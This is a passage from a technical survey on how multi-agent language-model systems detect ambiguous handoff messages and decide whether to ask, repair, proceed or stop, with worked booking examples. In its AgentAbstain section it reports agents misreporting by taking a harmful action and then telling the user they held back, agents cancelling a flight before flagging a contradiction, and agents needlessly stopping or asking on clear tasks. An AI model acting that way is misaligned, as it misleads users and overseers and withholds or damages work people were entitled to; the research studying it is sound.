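The simplest way to detect an ambiguous instruction is to give a language model the message, the receiver's tools and the current state of the bookings, and ask whether more than one action would fit. If the model identifies more than one, the work stops. The version that takes the least compute is a single sentence in the receiver's own prompt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes such a prompt, which tells the agent to seek clarification if the goal is "ambiguous or missing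 key details". A separate checker needs one extra model call per message.

*Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity* (Naik, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses one agent to label a question as incomplete, ambiguous or normal, and another to rewrite a faulty question before a model answers it. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-4-Scout, this gave better answers and shorter conversations, but it wasn't worth the extra calls when the question already had enough context. Rewriting can also hide ambiguity in instructions between agents. If nothing in the context shows whether "clear" means archive or cancel, the rewriter can only insert a default without flagging it.

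Asking a checker directly whether an instruction has several readings fails if the checker finds only the one reading that the receiver found. Ivanova and colleagues had models propose a robot's next step and label it "certain" or "uncertain". With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the labels distinguished the ambiguous task from its unambiguous counterpart in only 3% to 4% of pairs. Those models are several generations old and current ones would probably do better, but recent results from *AgentAbstain* and *AM-Bench* give little reason to rely on a model's unaided judgement.

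### Several evaluators, or a debate

Having several evaluators look for different problems can reduce the risk of settling on a single reading. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) describes five evaluators, created by giving one model five different prompts. One prompt led the model through the instruction step by step. The others covered wording, context, the order of actions, and safety. Each evaluator scored the instruction from 0 (clear) to 10 (highly ambiguous).

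The system then compares the five scores with those of instructions that people have already labelled. Let μ be the mean of the five scores and σ² their variance, and let m be the average score of the labelled instructions in one class, either clear or ambiguous. The distance from that class is

|μ − m| + 0.5σ².

For each class, the system calculates the share of labelled examples that are at least as far from the class average as the new instruction is. If this share is above 10% for only one class, the instruction goes into that class. Otherwise the system marks it as uncertain, which can also trigger a question. "Cut the tissue" had a mean score of 5.4. About 80% of the ambiguous examples were at least as far from their average, but only 2% of the clear ones were, so the system flagged it as ambiguous and asked which tissue to cut and where. "Grasp the tissue from the left edge" had a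 mean score of 4.2 and passed as clear. The system needs the labelled examples to determine that the cutoff falls between these two scores.

The test had 20 ambiguous and 20 clear instructions. With Gemma 3 12B, the system caught 17 of the ambiguous instructions and wrongly flagged 4 of the clear ones, for an accuracy of 82.5%. With Llama 3.2 11B, it caught 16 and wrongly flagged 8, for 70%. The test is too small for a precise estimate, since catching 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 64% to 95%. The system's setup also used 40 labelled examples, and the paper doesn't say that these were different from the test instructions. If they were the same, the accuracy on new instructions would probably be lower.

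Answers to five prompts from one model still share that model's tendencies. *Beyond Single Models* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025), by the same researchers, tests a debate between three different small models. The models receive instructions for a robot at a table with coloured blocks and bowls. The leader either declares the instruction clear or proposes a clarifying question, and two followers agree or object. The leader revises its proposal until both followers agree, for up to five rounds. The results table shows how often each arrangement recognised an ambiguous instruction.

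| Model | Alone | Leading a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 80.0% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 13.3% | 40.0% |

The best debate therefore performed slightly worse than Gemma alone. Mistral may have improved so much because Gemma was one of its followers. When Gemma led, it seems to have abandoned correct answers in response to the two weaker models. The debates also took 22 to 28 seconds on average, which would be a long delay if every message between agents needed one.

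The scores come only from ambiguous instructions, so a model that always asked a question would have scored 100%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 60 instructions, 20 for each of three types. Some of these instructions are arguably not ambiguous. One type replaced "red" with a word such as "crimson", but the table held only red, yellow and green blocks, so a model that called the instruction clear lost a point for a reasonable answer.

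### Sampling the actions an instruction leads to

A checker can see what the receiver would do with the message instead of asking for an opinion about it. It gives the receiver's model the message and the receiver's context, asks for the next action, and repeats this several times without running any tools. The model has to sample with some randomness, or every answer would be the same.

Suppose that ten samples of "clear the old bookings" give six archive, three cancel and one delete. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. If pᵢ is the share of samples that choose action i, the entropy in bits is

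H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy here is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 1.30 bits. If all ten samples agreed, it would be zero. An even split between two actions gives 1 bit, and one between three gives 1.58. The checker flags the message if the entropy is above a chosen limit.

The checker has to group the samples by action before it counts them. "Move past trips to the archive" and "archive every booking that has ended" are worded differently but lead to the same tool call. If each wording counted as a separate answer, even a clear instruction such as "cancel booking 4471" could have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, because a model can word the plan differently in all ten samples. Counting by wording can also hide a disagreement, since ten plans that all say "clear the bookings" would have zero entropy even if some of them call the archive tool and others the delete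 tool.

Grouping by tool name alone is too coarse because the arguments matter too. If three of the six archive samples cover all past trips and the other three cover only trips over a year old, there are four actions, with shares of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. The entropy is then 1.90 bits, and the split shows that "old" is unclear too. Differences that nobody cares about, such as the order in which the agent archives the bookings, should not create new groups. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar rule to questions, with a prompt that tells the model to merge two interpretations if the same answer would satisfy both.

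Sampling's most serious weakness is that it measures disagreement, not error. If the chat agent meant "cancel" and all ten samples archive the bookings, the entropy is zero and the message passes, even though the booking agent would misread it every time. More samples from the same model don't help if its preferred reading never changes.

Sampling can also miss a rare reading. A model that would delete the records 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never doing so in ten samples (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Entropy also does not measure harm. If nine samples archive the records and one deletes them, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, less than the 1 bit for an even split between two harmless filing methods. A checker should therefore look at the sampled actions as well as the entropy, and the harm each action could do matters for the later decision whether to ask.

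Drawing ten samples requires ten model responses, though they can run at the same time. Having the model list several readings in one response takes less computation. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains that a model writing a list can see the readings it has already given, which encourages it to look for new ones, while independent samples vary only if the model is already unsure. A list may therefore reveal a reading that would never come up in ten samples. But it can also include readings that no sender would have meant, and it doesn't show how likely the receiver is to act on each. For an important message, a checker could use the list to find possible readings and the samples to see which ones the receiver follows.

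### Measuring doubt about one argument

A tool call has named arguments, so a checker can also measure uncertainty about each one. For the Sydney flight, the destination and number of nights are certain, but the departure airport could be one of several. The checker can then identify what the sender needs to supply, which it can't do from an overall score for the message.

The checker has the model list possible values for the argument and records the probability the model gives to each. Some systems then use conformal prediction, a statistical method for deciding which values to keep. They first run the model on cases with known answers and record the probability it gives to the correct value. They then choose a cut-off that the correct value reached in, say, 90% of those cases. On a new message, they keep every value at or above the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives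 Melbourne 0.55, Brisbane 0.40 and Adelaide 0.05. Melbourne and Brisbane both remain, so the airport is still ambiguous. If only one value remained, the agent would use it.

The 90% figure holds only if new messages resemble the solved cases, and it doesn't indicate how many values will remain. In *AmbiK*, three methods based on conformal prediction did poorly on ambiguous kitchen tasks. In most cases, the robot either never asked for help or always asked. Each ambiguous task was paired with a clear version, and every method gave the ambiguous version a longer list of options in fewer than half of the pairs. The GPT models in particular gave the top option a much higher probability than the rest, so the list often had just one entry.

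The method also fails to flag a missing argument if the model is confident in its guess. In one *AgentAbstain* task, the user wanted World Bank data, but the instruction no longer included the year. The records covered several years, and Gemini 3 Flash chose 2020 without comment. Tracing the argument to its source, by checking whether "2020" appeared anywhere in the request, would have been more reliable. Looking at one argument at a time can also miss a conflict between two, such as an arrival on Monday and a hotel room from Tuesday, because each is definite on its own.

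Agents' logs may offer another signal with little extra work. Wen and colleagues checked whether the words in each search came from the user's question, earlier searches or documents already found. When questions were underspecified, a larger share of the words came from none of these sources, which suggests that the agent was relying on what it had learned in training. They propose this share as a possible warning sign but did not test how well it works as a detector.

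### What carries over to messages between agents

Nearly all of this evidence concerns instructions from people, or instructions written to resemble them. The methods apply to any message, and so does the finding that agents seldom ask about a missing restriction. That finding matters a great deal for handoffs because summaries tend to drop restrictions first.

The rates are less likely to carry over, because a subagent usually sees less of the background than an agent that talks to the user. A phrase that was clear to the sender may therefore be ambiguous to the receiver, and a checker that has all of the orchestrator's context can miss that ambiguity. Naik and colleagues also call a question ambiguous for a particular receiver in a particular context, although their formal test is whether an all-knowing oracle would return more than one answer.

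An agent may also remove the signs of ambiguity when it passes on a request. For example, when GPT-5 mistook a novel for a song, a detector would have found nothing unclear in its message to the subagent. The system therefore needs one check on the user's request before the orchestrator delegates anything, and another on each handoff message, using only the context the receiver has.

Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, tested messages between language models by sending the same message to several receivers and asking each a multiple-choice question about what it had been told to do. The options were the intended task, a few similar but different tasks, and "none of these". They asked the question six times, varying the wording and the order of the options. In a separate run, the receiver carried out the task without seeing the options. This distinguishes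 a receiver that misunderstood the task from one that understood it but couldn't do it.

The rate of misunderstanding differed between receivers by a factor of 4 to 13, and the ranking of the receivers changed from one dataset to another. A message that works well with one model may therefore fail with another. The multiple-choice question can miss misunderstandings because it shows the receiver alternatives that it might not generate by itself. A receiver could pick the right task from the list and still misinterpret the message without the list.

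Yang and colleagues also had a model rewrite the messages, targeting features linked to misunderstanding. In a separate call, the same model checked the rewrites and rejected any that changed the action, its target, its scope or its conditions. Misunderstandings fell by 44% compared with the original messages and by 40% compared with a general rewrite, which implies that the general rewrite removed only about 7% of them. Most of the gain came from a repair that helped every receiver, so a sender can prevent many misunderstandings without knowing which model will read its message. In a later experiment, letting the sender query the receiver before writing lowered the failure rate only from 3.84% to 3.79%.

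Many systems use the same model for the sender and the receiver, and there does not yet seem to be a direct test of whether such a pair shares a blind spot. Sharing a model may reduce misunderstandings between the agents while making their shared mistakes about the user harder to find. For example, if the model usually reads "clear" as "archive", the receiver will probably interpret "clear" correctly when the sender means "archive". But if the user meant "cancel", both agents will agree on the wrong action, and a detector that samples the same model will report zero entropy. The agents may still disagree, because two copies of a model with different prompts and contexts can read a message differently.

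Using a different model as the checker should help with habits peculiar to one model, but nearly all models share some blind spots. On 16 of the 263 task pairs in *AgentAbstain*, almost all 17 models carried out the unambiguous version correctly, but at most one held back on the version where it should have. To prevent mistakes like these, a team needs to establish the meaning without relying on a model. It can write down what "clear" means in its booking system, or replace the word with the name of the intended tool.

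## Deciding whether to ask, repair, proceed or stop

When a check finds a gap in a message or a second way to read it, the receiver can ask someone, repair the message with information the system already holds, proceed on its best guess, or stop. An agent that asked about everything would be safe but nearly useless, because the contractor could have booked the trip faster alone. The right choice depends on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do, and what it would take to prevent it.

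### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask when the loss it expects to avoid by asking is greater than the cost of the question. Suppose the budget holder has approved the Sydney trip and only the departure airport is missing. The booking agent estimates from the contractor's earlier trips that the airport is 70% likely to be Melbourne and 30% likely to be Brisbane. Asking would cost about 15 Australian dollars, counting the contractor's time and the delay.

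| | Flexible ticket | Non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of choosing the wrong airport | $20 of rebooking work | $450 fare |
| Expected loss from booking Melbourne now (30%) | $6 | $135 |
| Cost of asking | $15 | $15 |
| Better choice | Book, and state the assumption | Ask first |

Asking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds the cost of the question divided by the cost of the mistake. That threshold is 3.3% for the non-refundable ticket and 75% for the flexible one. With only two possible cities, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so asking about the flexible ticket is never worthwhile.

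A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for this difference. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure would ask about both tickets at 70% confidence and about neither at 92%. But at 92%, the expected loss on the non-refundable ticket is still $36, more than twice the cost of asking.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the rule in a general form. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent assigns to intent θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a if that is the true intent. Without asking, the best action has an expected value of

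V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

An answer y to question q changes the agent's probabilities to b_y. The value of the information is the expected improvement,

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

where p(y) is the chance of getting that answer. The agent picks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c, where c is the cost of asking, and acts immediately if that figure is not above zero. For the non-refundable ticket, V(b) is −$135 before the question and zero after a reliable answer, so asking is worth $135 − $15 = $120.

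In their method, a language model estimates the probabilities, drafts questions with a limited set of answers, and simulates how each answer would change its estimates. They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The method is called parameter-free, but someone still has to set the cost of a question and the cost of a mistake. If the model is overconfident, the method can also fail to ask when it should. A booking agent that put Melbourne at 99% would expect to lose only $4.50 and wouldn't ask, even if Brisbane was just as likely. Because the method looks only one question ahead, it can also overlook two questions that are useful only together.

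A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is. In the benchmark Ask2Decide (*From Questions to Decisions*, 2026), an agent receives a request and incomplete records, and an operator who has the missing facts answers questions about specific objects. Each task is an optimization problem, so a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. Most handoffs don't have a solver, but a designer can approximate this calculation by changing one field at a time and checking whether the receiver's action changes.

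The penalty for asking a question can also depend on its length. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applies no penalty to a message up to a set number of words. Beyond that length the penalty rises steadily, and at twice that length it equals the value of a perfect answer.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer can be valuable because it changes what the agent is authorised to do, even if it doesn't change what the agent believes. A booking agent that is 98% sure the budget holder will approve the trip would learn almost nothing by asking, but it isn't allowed to buy the ticket without that approval. Calculating whether a question is worth asking is only appropriate for gaps the agent is allowed to fill itself, which don't include the contractor's approval condition.

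### Whom to ask, and what to do if nobody knows

The sender is the obvious one to ask, but it may not have the answer. The chat agent, for example, never had the departure airport.

| Missing item | Who can settle it | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any restriction applies | The chat agent, or the contractor's saved message | Treat buying as forbidden |
| Departure airport | The contractor | Compare hotels, or consider a flexible ticket |
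| Approval of the cost | The budget holder | Buy nothing |
| What "clear" means in "clear the old bookings" | Whoever chose the word | Leave the bookings alone |

A question to another agent costs a few cents at most, so it can be worthwhile even if that agent seldom knows the answer. If a question to the chat agent costs 5 cents and getting the correct airport saves $135 on average, asking saves money overall if the chat agent knows the airport more than 0.04% of the time. But this assumes the chat agent says "unknown" when it doesn't know.

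*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember their users' preferences, gives a formal result on when to ask if answers are unreliable. Suppose there are two options and a wrong action counts as a loss of 1. If asking a question adds a loss of κ and the answer is wrong with probability ε, always asking has an expected loss of κ + ε. This is better than guessing when κ + ε is smaller than the error rate of the best guess.

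For the non-refundable ticket, κ is 15/450, or 0.033, and the best guess is wrong 30% of the time, so asking the contractor is worthwhile if the reply is wrong less than about 27% of the time. A chat agent that always answers with the head office airport, Melbourne, would be wrong 30% of the time, as often as the booking agent's own guess, so asking it would gain nothing.

A sender that doesn't know the answer should say so and forward the question in its original wording to someone who might. It should return the answer unchanged and name the source. The question also needs a deadline, after which the agent moves on to work that doesn't depend on the answer.

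If the deadline passes without an answer, an action that suits every plausible answer may be better than a guess. Suppose the flexible ticket costs $60 more than the non-refundable one. Buying it has an expected extra cost of $66 ($60 for the flexibility and $6 for possible rebooking), compared with an expected loss of $135 on the cheaper ticket. If the approved budget doesn't cover the extra $60, the agent has to stop and report what it still needs.

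### AgentAsk: a small model that asks at each handoff

Few systems record the probabilities and costs that the rule requires. Lin and colleagues, whose four types of message fault appeared earlier, instead trained a small language model to decide. Their AgentAsk module reads each outgoing message and its immediate context, and a gate determines whether to ask a question. If so, the module chooses which agent to ask and writes a short question. Otherwise it passes the message on unchanged.

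The module is a small model that first learns by imitation. A stronger model reviews logs of failed runs and marks where it would ask a question, and whom and what it would ask. The module learns to reproduce those decisions. These examples can't show what happens after a question, so a second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward the module for its results on tasks. A question earns +1 if the handoff needs no further question and −1 if it does, while not asking earns zero. The module also loses reward for asking repeatedly and gets a small bonus for correct formatting. Success on the whole task earns a further reward, which counts for more as training goes on.

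This scheme can give a needless question +1, because nothing is left to clarify afterwards, and it penalizes repetition only from the second question on. The reward for the final result discourages a single needless question only if the question makes that result worse. Still, training with all the rewards worked better than training with the final-result reward alone. On the programming benchmark MBPP, a system called MasRouter solved 79.0% of tasks without the module, 79.7% when training used only the final result, and 83.6% with all the rewards.

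Lin and colleagues added the module to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on five benchmarks. Average scores started between 78.5% and 80.0% and rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points. With GPT-5 asking the questions, they rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points. (The paper's abstract combines the 4.69-point gain from GPT-5 with an overhead below 10%, which belongs to the small module.)

The table compares different askers for MasRouter on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

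| Who asks | Accuracy | Time taken (no asker = 100) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93.3% | 100 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with no special training | 94.6% | 118 | 16.0% |
| Small model after imitation only | 94.0% | 105 | 5.3% |
| Small model after both stages | 94.9% | 108 | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 129 | 34.0% |

GPT-4o-mini, which was also the model doing the tasks, achieved most of the improvement without any training in when to ask. The differences between the best three results are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The main benefit of the training on this benchmark was therefore that it made questions cheaper.

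One question was enough to resolve 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of corrupted values, but only 58.3% of drifting references and 49.5% of mismatches between task and agent. A short answer can usually supply a missing detail, but it doesn't change an agent's skills. The percentages count cases that needed no further question, whether or not the final answer was right.

The gains may not carry over to current systems. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and today's models largely solve all five benchmarks, leaving fewer mistakes to catch. The benchmark questions are also mostly complete, so the module was mainly correcting faults that the agents had introduced, and it never had to decide whether to interrupt a person.

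### BRIDGE: checking whether a repair is likely to help

*BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that many gaps do no harm. Its system, released in October 2026, acts only on gaps where a repair has usually helped in earlier tests.

The system begins with a list of the facts a task requires, the agent that should supply each one and the agent that needs it. During the run, ordinary code builds a graph of which agent produced, sent, received and used each fact. The system then looks for three kinds of gap.

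| Gap | What happened | Example from the Sydney trip |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | The fact reached the right agent, which did not use it | The booking agent has the price limit but searches without it |
| Missing | The fact appears nowhere in the visible record | Nobody has stated the departure airport |
| Misrouted | The fact went to the wrong agent | The approval went only to the hotel agent |

If there are several gaps, the system addresses the earliest, since later ones may follow from it. Repairs include asking the agent responsible for the fact, fetching it from a place the receiver can access, and working a fact the receiver already has into the outgoing message, which the paper calls "integrate". If the fact exists only in the sender's private context, the system can't fetch it and has to ask.

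To find out which repairs help, the researchers built 200 practice runs. Fifty were clean, and the other 150 were split evenly among the three gaps, with one gap in each run. They copied a run at the handoff, then continued one copy with the repair and the other without it. They labeled a repair helpful if only the repaired copy succeeded, harmful if only the unrepaired copy did, and neutral if both had the same outcome. Test programs judged success, so the labels didn't depend on a language model's opinion.

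These results feed a utility gate. For a repair that helps in a share r_help of cases, is neutral in r_neutral and harms in r_harm, the utility is

u = 1.0 r_help − 0.25 r_neutral − 2.0 r_harm − 0.25 c,

where c is the cost, which the researchers set at 1 for every repair. The gate allows a repair if u is above zero, it did harm in at most 5% of cases, and there were at least five cases. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, "integrate" helped in 12 of 25 cases and never did harm, so its utility was

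1.0 × 0.48 − 0.25 × 0.52 − 2.0 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.10.

If a repair never does harm, every case it doesn't help is neutral, and the formula simplifies to u = 1.25 r_help − 0.5. The repair then breaks even if it helps in 40% of cases. At the highest permitted harm rate, 5%, it has to help in 47% of cases to break even.

The gate is based on little evidence. Twelve successes in 25 cases are compatible with a true help rate from about 30% to 67%, so the true rate could be below the break-even point. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the only repair that passed the gate was "integrate" for unused facts, which had helped in 4 of 6 cases.

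Once a repair passes the gate, the system saves the original message, makes the repair and checks that the gap has closed without breaking any other link in the graph. If the check fails, the system restores the original message and sends that. This rollback works only because the message has not gone out yet, and it can't undo an action such as a purchase.

### Why BRIDGE rejected questions

Asking failed the gate on both models. It helped in 8 of 52 cases with DeepSeek (utility −0.31) and in 10 of 40 with GPT-5.6-Terra (utility −0.19). Su and colleagues write that asking for facts lowers utility when the receiver already has them, because it distracts the receiver.

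Their calibration figures show no such effect on results. None of the 92 questions turned a success into a failure, so the negative utilities come entirely from the two charges that the researchers chose, one for the cost of the repair and one for changing nothing. The second charge is meant to cover delay and disturbance, but the researchers assumed its size and did not measure it. (Zero harm in 92 cases doesn't prove that questions are harmless either, since a true harm rate of 3% would still be possible.)

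Whether asking passes the gate depends on the size of the penalties in the formula. The formula subtracts 0.25 of a rescued task's value for each question, and another 0.25 if the question changes nothing. If both penalties were 0.05, the break-even help rate would fall from 40% to about 10%, and asking would pass on both models. For a $450 ticket, a question between agents costs a few cents, which is far less than even the lower penalty. A team that borrows this gate should therefore set the weights from its own costs.

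### What BRIDGE achieved

The main tests used SILO-BENCH, where agents must combine information that each holds separately, and TeamBench, where agents with fixed roles work on tasks such as code review. Each benchmark has 90 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded fully.

| System | SILO-BENCH, DeepSeek | SILO-BENCH, GPT-5.6-Terra | TeamBench, DeepSeek | TeamBench, GPT-5.6-Terra |
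|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 63.3% | 68.9% | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| AgentAsk, adapted | 61.1% | 65.6% | 53.3% | 48.9% |
| BRIDGE | 75.6% | 77.8% | 60.0% | 52.2% |

In this comparison, AgentAsk lowered the rate of full success on SILO-BENCH by two to three points and raised it on TeamBench by two to four. It also raised the average partial-progress score on SILO-BENCH, from 65.8% to 78.9% with DeepSeek, so the questions helped somewhat even though fewer tasks fully succeeded. But this version is an adaptation in which the tested model decides when to ask, so the results provide little evidence about Lin and colleagues' trained module.

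Without its gate, BRIDGE tried to repair every gap, and its success rate on SILO-BENCH with DeepSeek fell to 56.7%, six fewer successful tasks out of 90 than with no intervention. The paper reports a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but the main text and appendix attach it to different comparisons. Removing the rollback also gave 56.7%. When DeepSeek judged for itself whether to repair, success was 70.0%, better than no intervention but worse than the calibrated gate.

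On SILO-BENCH with DeepSeek, the full system rescued 16 tasks but caused 5 others to fail, so even selective repair causes some failures. A repair can also succeed without saving the task. In one TeamBench case, the system fetched the missing fact and confirmed that it had arrived, but the agents failed at a later step.

The 8.9-point gain in SILO-BENCH success with GPT-5.6-Terra is harder to interpret. According to the paper's account of token use, at all 429 handoffs it monitored, the gate rejected every rewrite that would have used extra tokens, so generated repairs can't explain the gain. Edits made by code alone or differences between runs might explain it, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

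The headline overhead of 2.0% for that model excludes the tokens BRIDGE used to look for gaps. With those included, token use rose by 20.4% with GPT-5.6-Terra and 50.5% with DeepSeek. Much of the extra token use therefore comes from looking for gaps, a step that still makes many errors.

### Training agents with information gain

Another approach is to reward an agent for how much it learns from a question. In Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a small model watches another agent work and can put a question to the user after each tool call. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal. The reward is

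(log P(goal | question and answer) − log P(goal)) / L,

where P is the probability the small model gives to the text of the goal and L is the length of that text. Suppose the goal is the single word "Brisbane", and the model's probability for it rises from 0.30 to 0.95 after the question "Which city are you leaving from?" The reward is ln(0.95/0.30), or about 1.15. A question that leaves the probability at 0.30 earns zero, the same as not asking, and one that confuses the model earns less than zero.

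During training, the simulated user reveals a detail only when the model asks a specific, relevant question. If it revealed the whole goal in response to any question, the model could earn high rewards by asking vague ones.

The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 500 customer-service runs for an online shop, then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model nearly five times as large asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was slightly lower than without questions, at 23.0%. When the researchers increased the number of questions one agent's helper had to ask, the success rate first rose and then fell, which suggests that surplus questions clutter the agent's context.

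These success rates are low mainly because the agents were weak. One of them, Qwen3-8B, solved 15.4% of tasks when given vague requests, 17.8% with the trained model's questions and 18.0% when given the user's full intent from the start. The questions produced nearly all the improvement that full information did. Questions would not have fixed the remaining failures, which had other causes.

The timing is a more serious problem for bookings. The small model intervenes after a tool call has returned a result. That is fine for a search, but if the call bought a non-refundable ticket, the question comes too late to prevent the purchase.

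*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that trains a model to answer questions about documents and tables, with the option of asking a simulated user first. The model receives separate rewards for when it asks and how it asks. CIGAsk scores a question's usefulness by having a frozen copy of the model estimate the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward for when to ask uses labels that mark each query as ambiguous or clear.

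| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

In one example, a user requested the amount of an "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for more context, received the same request reworded, and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the right figure.

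The researchers then removed each reward in turn. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model answering financial questions. The answer score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Asked on ambiguous queries | Asked on clear queries | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| No reward for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
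| No reward for how to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

Without the reward for timing, the model rarely asks. Without the reward for usefulness, it still asks often but benefits less from the replies. When the model being trained scored its own questions, instead of the frozen copy scoring them, the answer score dropped to 0.607.

Most of the model's questions would be needless at the 26% rate on clear queries, because only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 queries, it would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so roughly 60% of its questions would be needless. The same training worked better on another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones, so about 17% of its questions would be needless. Each of these results comes from a single training run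 with a cooperative simulated user.

Neither method accounts for stakes. A question about seat preference can produce as much information as one about the departure airport, even though a mistake about the airport matters more. Agents trained this way still need to weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking, particularly before an action they can't reverse.

### Agents that stop too late or too often

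Without these methods, agents often proceed when they should hold back. Liu and colleagues' AgentAbstain pairs each workable task with a version that the agent should question or decline. It covers eight reasons for holding back, including unclear instructions, conflicting requirements, failed tools and risks that the agent discovers along the way. Across 17 models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the workable tasks but held back on only 59.1% of the others. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

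Agents were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake. They held back correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending money, and on 61.8% of tasks that only involved getting information. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, the agent had already received it from a tool in 74% of the failures.

An agent can cause harm if it acts before asking about a problem in its instructions. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory requirements. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user without a ticket. A careful agent would have checked that a suitable replacement existed before cancelling.

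In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the harmful action and then told the user it had held back. In another 17.8%, the agent didn't take the action but gave no explanation. This silence is also a problem in a chain of agents, because the sender doesn't learn that it needs to supply something.

Models also make the opposite error of stopping or asking when the task is clear. The table shows how differently they balance the two errors.

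| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

The first two models, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are practically tied on the combined score, but they suit different work. This comparison uses the earlier costs of $15 for a needless question and $450 for a wrong non-refundable ticket. It assumes that one booking in ten has a fault that should stop the agent, and it counts every miss on a workable task as a needless question. On those assumptions, Opus's errors cost about $12.60 per booking and Gemini's about $16.90. For flexible tickets, where a wrong booking costs $20, Opus's errors cost about $3.60 per booking and Gemini's about $2.00.

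This calculation is rough, because some misses on workable tasks were ordinary failures to finish the job. Each model attempted each task only once, and every task involved a single agent whose questions were never answered. A team can make the same comparison for its own system by counting needless questions and wrongful actions separately, then weighting each by how much harm it does in that team's work.

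## Checking the receiver's understanding before it acts

A booking agent can receive a clear, complete message and still plan the wrong trip. The last easy chance to catch the mistake is after the agent has chosen its actions but before it carries them out. The sender can ask the receiver to restate the task, a separate checker can trace each planned action back to the request, or the sender can include a test with the instruction.

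### Asking the receiver to restate the task

In a restatement, the receiver tells the sender what it will do, under which conditions and with which assumptions. The sender compares this with its intent and corrects any differences before the work starts.

Suppose the chat agent sends its original short message about the trip to Sydney and asks the booking agent to confirm the task. The booking agent replies that it will book flights and a hotel near the venue, for two nights, for an employee going to next week's conference. The chat agent finds nothing wrong, and the booking agent buys a business-class ticket from Melbourne, where the company has its head office. A language model can repeat a message it has misinterpreted, so repetition shows little more than that the message arrived.

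The chat agent learns more if it asks for the planned actions, the values they need and the origin of each value.

| What the booking agent plans | Origin | Chat agent's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney, two nights near the venue | The message | Correct |
| Traveller is an executive | Assumed from "employee" | Wrong, she is a contractor |
| Departure from Melbourne | Assumed, head office | Unknown, ask the contractor |
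| Business class | Assumed, usual for executives | Wrong, policy is economy |
| Pay as soon as a good fare appears | Assumed, no condition in the message | Wrong, wait for approval |

The chat agent can correct three of these lines itself, but it never received the departure airport, so it must be allowed to answer "unknown". It should also compare the plan with the contractor's message, in case it misread the request.

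A receiver's restatement can leave out an assumption that the receiver doesn't recognise as one. Asking for the exact tool call helps, since a call to make the purchase has to specify an airport. The receiver might also do something other than what it said it would, as agents often did in the MAST audit. The purchasing tool can guard against this by rejecting any call that differs from the approved plan.

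An orchestrator that sees only a subagent's final message can delegate twice. It first asks only for a plan, then sends the corrected plan with an instruction to carry it out.

### Evidence from aviation and hospitals

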